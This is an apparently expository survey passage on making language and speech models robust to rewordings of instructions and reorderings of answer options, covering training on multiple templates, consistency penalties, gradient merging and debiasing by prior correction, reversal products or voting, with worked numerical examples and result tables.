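Training a model on only one wording of an instruction doesn't teach it to treat other wordings the same way. The model can reach the same low loss (the quantity that training reduces) by linking the task to a single word as by learning what the instruction means. Adding a second wording with the same correct answers makes some of those links useless, and the more the wordings differ, the less they share apart from the task. UniverSLU's 15 wordings per task may have helped in this way, although its flat scores alone don't show how much.

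### More wordings

Early evidence was mixed on whether training on more wordings of each task helps. Wei and colleagues found that extra templates per dataset made little difference to accuracy on new tasks. For T0, more prompts per dataset raised typical accuracy and often narrowed the spread between prompts. INSTRUCTOR, a 2022 model that computes embeddings according to an instruction, showed a much wider performance gap between its best and worst paraphrased instructions when trained without the Super-NaturalInstructions tasks.

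Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, varied the number of templates used to train two small models, Llama 3.2 (1 billion parameters) and Qwen3 (0.6 billion). The models learned from one, two or three templates per dataset, or from larger sets that averaged 5.3 and 6.3 per dataset. More templates generally raised both the average score and the worst template's score, but each extra template helped less than the one before. Training on only the templates that had worked best in an earlier run did not match training on the full set, and the best choice for one model was usually not the best for another.

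In *CoTinyVLA*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) had only 40 commands for training a 0.9-billion-parameter robot policy. They wrote 20 paraphrases of each, such as "grab" for "pick up", and used a random paraphrase in 80% of training samples. Without this step, success on reworded commands fell by 12.3 points, while success under six other kinds of change, such as new lighting or camera angles, stayed the same. The paraphrases therefore helped specifically with changes in wording.

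Lee and colleagues trained with only one random seed, so they can't say how much the result varies between runs. They also did not check that the paraphrases kept the original meaning. The benefit was uneven, too. On the suite with the longest tasks, the full model succeeded on 68.9% of reworded commands, compared with 94.8% for the best of the larger models.

### Steadier answers or better formatting?

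Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026), in *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, compared several training methods on four models. They trained on 48 datasets and tested on 11 others whose task types were absent from training. Their main score is ROUGE-L, which measures the overlap between the model's written answer and the reference answer.

Training on several templates instead of one raised the small Llama model's average score from 47.9 to 53.4, and its score with the worst template from 21.0 to 36.3. As a control, the single-template training was repeated for five epochs (passes through the data) to give about as many training steps. This raised the worst-template score only to 24.2, so the variety of templates mattered, not just the extra training.

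They also measured accuracy when a model only has to rank the possible answers by probability. The table compares the two measures, and each figure is the gap in points between the best and worst templates. The multi-template version used one template per training batch.

| Model | Written answers: one template | Written answers: several | Ranked answers: one template | Ranked answers: several |
|---|---|---|---|---|
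| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 41.9 | 27.1 | 14.2 | 15.5 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 21.1 | 23.0 | 19.4 | 20.7 |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 31.0 | 19.9 | 10.3 | 9.2 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 33.7 | 29.8 | 7.3 | 6.8 |

The gap narrowed for three of the four models with written answers, but hardly changed for any of them with ranked answers. Much of the benefit may therefore come from writing the answer in the expected form whatever the template, rather than from choosing the right answer more consistently. Sadrieh and Štefánik reasonably prefer the written score, because ranking hides changes in what a model would write. But UniverSLU already gives a valid option number every time, so it has little to gain from better formatting.

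A large gap also remained after every kind of training. Averaged over the four models, it was about 56% of the average written score after training with one template and 40% to 47% after training with several. The templates vary the framing and option order as well as the wording, so paraphrasing alone would probably cause a smaller gap.

Putting four solved examples in the prompt without any training beat single-template training only for the larger Qwen model. The examples also lengthen every request, whereas a developer trains the model only once.

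### Penalising disagreement

Ordinary training on several wordings of the same item teaches the model the right answer for each wording separately, without comparing its outputs across wordings. Several methods add a loss term that compares these outputs.

Sun and colleagues proposed one after measuring how much accuracy unseen wordings cost:

loss = cross-entropy + 0.8 × KL divergence

Cross-entropy is the usual training loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right answer, averaged over its tokens. The KL divergence measures how far apart the model's outputs are for a reference instruction and a paraphrase of it. For two probability distributions p and q over the possible next tokens y, it is

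KL(p, q) = Σ p(y) log(p(y) / q(y))

If a model gives "angry" 70% and "sad" 30% under one wording, but 40% and 60% under another, the divergence is 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.4) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.6), or about 0.18. If both wordings gave "sad" 60%, the divergence would be zero, even if the speaker was angry. Agreement lowers the penalty whether or not the answer is right, so the cross-entropy term has to keep the answers correct.

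The researchers kept the model's weights fixed and trained a soft prompt, a short series of vectors placed before the instruction. These vectors act like extra words, but training can give them any values. GPT-4 wrote the paraphrases. The table shows accuracy on the BIG-bench tasks for the 7-billion-parameter Alpaca and the 3-billion-parameter Flan-T5.

| Additional training | Alpaca: seen wordings | Alpaca: unseen | Flan-T5: seen | Flan-T5: unseen |
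|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.6% | 42.9% | 56.1% | 51.9% |
| All weights, no penalty | 44.4% | 42.1% | 48.2% | 42.3% |
| All weights, with penalty | 45.6% | 42.8% | 47.7% | 43.1% |
| Soft prompt, no penalty | 47.5% | 43.0% | 55.9% | 52.1% |
| Soft prompt, with penalty | 47.9% | 46.6% | 55.9% | 53.7% |

The soft prompt with the penalty reduced the gap between seen and unseen wordings from 4.7 to 1.3 points for Alpaca and from 4.2 to 2.2 for Flan-T5. Almost all the improvement came from the penalty, since a soft prompt trained on the same paraphrases without it made practically no difference.

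Fine-tuning all of Flan-T5's weights on the paraphrases without the penalty lowered its MMLU accuracy with seen wordings from 48.1% to 39.4%. The paraphrases came from only 986 training examples, so the model may have lost more general ability than it gained in robustness. A soft prompt is less risky because a developer can remove it to restore the original model.

### Comparing representations

Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Instruction Tuning*, apply the penalty to a model's internal representations instead of its outputs. Their method, CoIN, compares each training example with a positive and several negatives. The positive has the same input and answer but a different wording of the instruction. The negatives have the same instruction but a different input and answer. The extra loss is

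−log [ exp(s⁺/τ) / (exp(s⁺/τ) + Σ exp(s⁻/τ)) ]

where s⁺ is the cosine similarity between the example's representation and the positive's, each s⁻ is the similarity to a negative, and τ is a constant set to 0.05. With a single negative, similarities of 0.9 to the positive and 0.8 to the negative give a loss of 0.13. Swapping the two raises it to 2.13. Training therefore pushes different wordings of the same item together and different items apart.

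The tests used tasks from the training data with unseen instructions, as in UniverSLU's wording test. Yan and colleagues report an average gain of 2.5 points over ordinary tuning on the same data. The gain was 4.4 points when a program had replaced words in the instruction, but only 1.5 for real paraphrases.

Sadrieh and Štefánik retested CoIN alongside PPCL, which penalises differences between outputs much as Sun and colleagues' method does. Neither reliably beat plain training on several templates. CoIN had the highest average score on the larger Qwen model, but by only half a point. An earlier comparison by Seleznyov and colleagues (2025) also included PPCL and multi-template training, but it tested smaller changes, such as different separators, and concentrated on methods that don't change the model's weights.

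The retest also suggests why the penalties failed. PPCL gave the small Llama model the most consistent outputs of any method on new items from the training tasks, but the least consistent on new tasks. CoIN's loss applies at the last token of the answer, and there it separated the representations of positives and negatives very well. On the Llama models, though, it did no better than plain training at the end of the prompt, before the answer appears. A model can tell positives from negatives at the last answer token by the answer alone, without relating the two wordings to each other.

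Sadrieh moved CoIN's comparison to the end of the prompt. This made representations of the same item much more alike at that position, but the answers did not become steadier, and the average score fell by 0.4 points for one small model and 4.4 for the other. Similar representations may therefore accompany robustness without causing it.

These results are discouraging for new tasks, but the penalties might still help a model with a fixed set of tasks. The researchers did not tune the weight of CoIN's penalty and tuned PPCL's only on the small models. However, when Sadrieh tested the methods on new items from familiar tasks, with familiar templates, plain multi-template training matched or beat the penalties on most models.

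### When wordings pull in different directions

Another possible obstacle is that different wordings produce different gradients for the same weights. A gradient gives the direction and size of the change to each weight that would reduce the loss. For 57% of the weights in the small Llama model, at least two templates for the same items produced gradients in opposite directions, and averaging the gradients cancelled about a fifth of their size.

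Sadrieh therefore merged the gradients differently. One of the two methods, Prompt-TIES, discards the smallest fifth of the changes for each template. For each weight, it then finds the direction with the larger total and averages only the changes in that direction. If three templates produce changes of +4, +3 and −2, the ordinary average is about +1.7, while the merged value is +3.5.

The aim was to make individual answers steadier, because differences between whole templates explained less than half of the instability. Sadrieh measured the rest with an interaction fraction:

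interaction fraction = 1 − (gap between the best and worst templates' average scores) / (average gap between the best and worst templates on each item)

In the ten-clip example, both wordings scored 70%, so the upper gap is zero. Four clips were right under only one wording, so the lower gap is 0.4 and the fraction is 1. Across the models and test datasets, the fraction averaged 54%. Dropping the worst template would therefore leave much of the instability, because the worst template differs from item to item.

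On the two small models, merging roughly halved the variance of each item's scores across templates. It lowered accuracy somewhat on Llama but not on Qwen. The advantage disappeared on the 8-billion-parameter models, where Sadrieh used LoRA, which uses fewer resources because it trains small added matrices instead of all the weights.

The variance figure leaves out items that a model gets wrong under every template, so the result looks better when an unstable item becomes consistently wrong. Sadrieh checked six unstable items by hand and found that the merged model gave the same answer under every template on four of them, including one it always got wrong.

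It is also uncertain whether conflicting gradients cause the sensitivity. Sadrieh and Štefánik tested a schedule that puts all templates of an item into the same update, which should produce the most interference. Its average scores were unremarkable, but it had the highest scores on the worst template for both small models. They recommend either using one template per batch or shuffling all the templates together, while in the thesis, Sadrieh prefers shuffling. The choice makes little difference to average scores, which differ by at most 1.5 points on any model in their joint results.

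### Noisy instructions

Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025), in *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, damaged the training instructions instead of paraphrasing them. They deleted, shuffled, replaced or inserted words, removed common words such as "the", or added spelling mistakes. They fine-tuned four models with 0% to 100% of the instructions damaged.

Training on damaged instructions produced small and mixed gains. When every test instruction was damaged, the 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 72.8% on MMLU after training only on damaged instructions, compared with 71.4% after training on clean ones. For the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, the difference was 0.1 points.

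One of the larger gains from training on damaged instructions was on a set of hard BIG-bench tasks whose instructions were also damaged. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 54.8% when half its training instructions were damaged, compared with 50.6% after clean training. It had scored 54.9% before any instruction tuning, so the noise prevented a loss rather than adding a new ability.

The results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, are hard to trust. The same Qwen model, trained on clean instructions, scored 80.6% with clean test instructions, 12.6% with a quarter of them damaged, and 44.6% with all of them damaged, though more damage should not raise the score. A scoring error seems likely, because scores on the damaged sets rise almost in proportion to the share of damaged instructions, as they would if answers to the clean instructions in those sets had been marked wrong.

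Training on noisy instructions may also make a model rely less on the instructions it is given. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on instructions with all their words in random order did no worse on clean benchmarks than one trained on the original instructions. Alajrami and colleagues suggest that models may infer much of the task from the input. Inferring the task this way would help with a misspelled request, but not when two different requests come with the same input.

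### What a model can lose

Training for robustness can damage what a model already does well, as it did with Flan-T5. In ISA-Bench, Li, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-Audio, an audio-language model, on varied and complex instructions. The model then followed instructions much better but lost some of its ability on tasks it had already mastered. A fair test of any such method must therefore include the old tasks in their original wordings.

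A model can also become too tolerant of differences in meaning between instructions, as base OpenVLA may have done after training on paraphrases. Neither of the penalties described above directly prevents this. The KL penalty only compares instructions that should lead to the same answer, and CoIN's negatives keep the instruction and change the input. A more suitable negative would keep the input and change the task. For example, a request to turn off the lights could be paired once with an instruction to identify the emotion and once with an instruction to identify the intent. The model could then lower its loss only by using the instruction.

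### Shuffling options during training

The simplest way to make answers less sensitive to option order is to shuffle the options in the training prompts. If every emotion prompt listed 0 sad, 1 neutral, 2 angry and 3 happy, the model could learn that an angry voice means 2 and ignore the list. That rule would fail once the options were reordered. If all orders are equally common in training, a fixed rule from voice to number is right only 25% of the time, so the model has to use the list to do better.

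UniverSLU's training prompts had shuffled options for this reason. Arora and colleagues report that shuffling helped but give no figures. Three orders per wording may also be too few to fully remove the link between an answer and its number. If the team reused the same three orders for every wording, at least one of the four numbers was never the right answer for an angry clip.

Shuffling also discourages position bias. Suppose a clip is equally likely to be angry or sad. A model that gives each option 50% has an average loss of ln 2, or 0.69. When shuffling puts the right answer first half the time, a model that gives 70% to whichever option is listed first has an average loss of (−ln 0.7 − ln 0.3)/2, or 0.78, so training favours the even split.

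When two options are almost tied, even a tiny remaining preference determines which one the model picks. Shuffling should make a model's changed answers less lopsided, but it can't be expected to stop these near-ties from flipping.

### Correcting the answer afterwards

Other methods leave the model unchanged and correct its answers. A made-up example shows how these methods differ. The model must label a clip of an angry speaker as angry, sad or neutral. Based on content alone, the model would weight these options 5:4:1, but for this clip it also doubles the weight of whichever option comes first, which is numbered 0.

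| Order of the list | Angry | Sad | Neutral | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| angry, sad, neutral | 0.67 | 0.27 | 0.07 | angry |
| angry, neutral, sad | 0.67 | 0.27 | 0.07 | angry |
| neutral, angry, sad | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.18 | angry |
| neutral, sad, angry | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.18 | angry |
| sad, angry, neutral | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.07 | sad |
| sad, neutral, angry | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.07 | sad |

*Prior correction* estimates the model's general preference for each label and divides it out. Zheng and colleagues call their version PriDe. It runs a small sample of questions through every rotation of their options and averages the logarithm of each label's probability. Each option appears once under each label, so the content cancels out and the preference remains. For every other question, the model answers once, and

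corrected score of an option = its probability / estimated preference for its label

Suppose the sample gives preferences of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 for the numbers 0, 1 and 2. With the order sad, angry, neutral, the corrected scores are 0.57/0.4 = 1.43 for sad and 0.36/0.3 = 1.20 for angry. Sad still scores higher, which is wrong, because the model's preference for the first option is stronger on this clip than on average. An estimate of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 would have put angry first, but finding the right values for each clip would require running all of its rotations.

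Variation of this kind may explain why prior correction left the flip rate almost unchanged in the tests by Ok and colleagues.

A *reversal product* is calculated by running the model on the list of options forwards and backwards, then multiplying the two probabilities for each option. For the order sad, angry, neutral and its reverse, the product is 0.36 × 0.45 = 0.16 for angry and 0.57 × 0.36 = 0.21 for sad. The method therefore gives "sad" for both orders, although the model had correctly answered "angry" for one of them. For the other two pairs of orders, the product gives "angry".

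This happens because "angry" is in the middle both times and never benefits from being first. Reversing the options cancels a preference that falls by the same factor from each place to the next, but not a special preference for the first place. On real questions, the reversal product removes about a third of flips, but some of the answers that stop flipping are wrong, as with this clip.

*Voting* asks the question with the options in several orders and takes the most common answer. Over the rotations of angry, sad, neutral, the clip gets two votes for angry and one for sad. Over all six orders, the result is four to two. Voting needs only the answers, so it also works with commercial models whose probabilities aren't available. In tests of audio-language models by Lin, Li and colleagues, it raised Phi-4-Multimodal's accuracy on MMAU from 65.3% to 69.2%. That model had a particularly strong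 position bias, so it had more room to improve than most.

Voting over all orders guarantees an answer that doesn't depend on the starting order, provided that a fixed rule breaks ties. Voting over rotations gives this guarantee only for rotations of the same list. Neither guarantees the right answer, since a wrong option can win the vote. The main disadvantage of voting is the number of times the model has to run:

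| Method | Runs with 3 options | Runs with 4 options | Runs with 12 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Prior correction, with a 5% sample | 1.10 on average | 1.15 on average | 1.55 on average |
| Reversal product | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Vote over rotations | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| Vote over all orders | 6 | 24 | 479,001,600 |

For UniverSLU, voting over rotations would take less computation than these counts suggest. The option list goes only into the decoder, so the encoder could process the recording once and the decoder could reuse the result for every order. Four short decoder runs per emotion clip would be practical in most applications.

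### Making the order invisible

A network can also be built so that the order of the list has no effect in the first place. One way is to compute each option's score from the question and that option alone:

score of option i = g(question, option i)

If a model scores each option independently of its position and of the other options, reordering the list changes only the order of the scores, and the same option still scores highest. An ordinary language model lacks this property because each option has a different position number and the network's representation of one option can depend on the others.

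Khan and L's modified version of Laya removes both, so its answers hardly ever changed when the options were reordered. Unlike voting, it needs only one run per question.

The design doesn't suit every list. An option such as "none of the above" depends on the others for its meaning, and choosing the best of several similar answers may require comparing them directly. Emotions and keywords don't have this problem, but UniverSLU would still need a different way of answering, because its option numbers reveal the order even if the position numbers don't. It could score the name of each emotion instead of writing a number. However, UniverSLU was 11 points more accurate on the emotion clips with the full list in the prompt than without it, and processing each option separately might lose some of that benefit.
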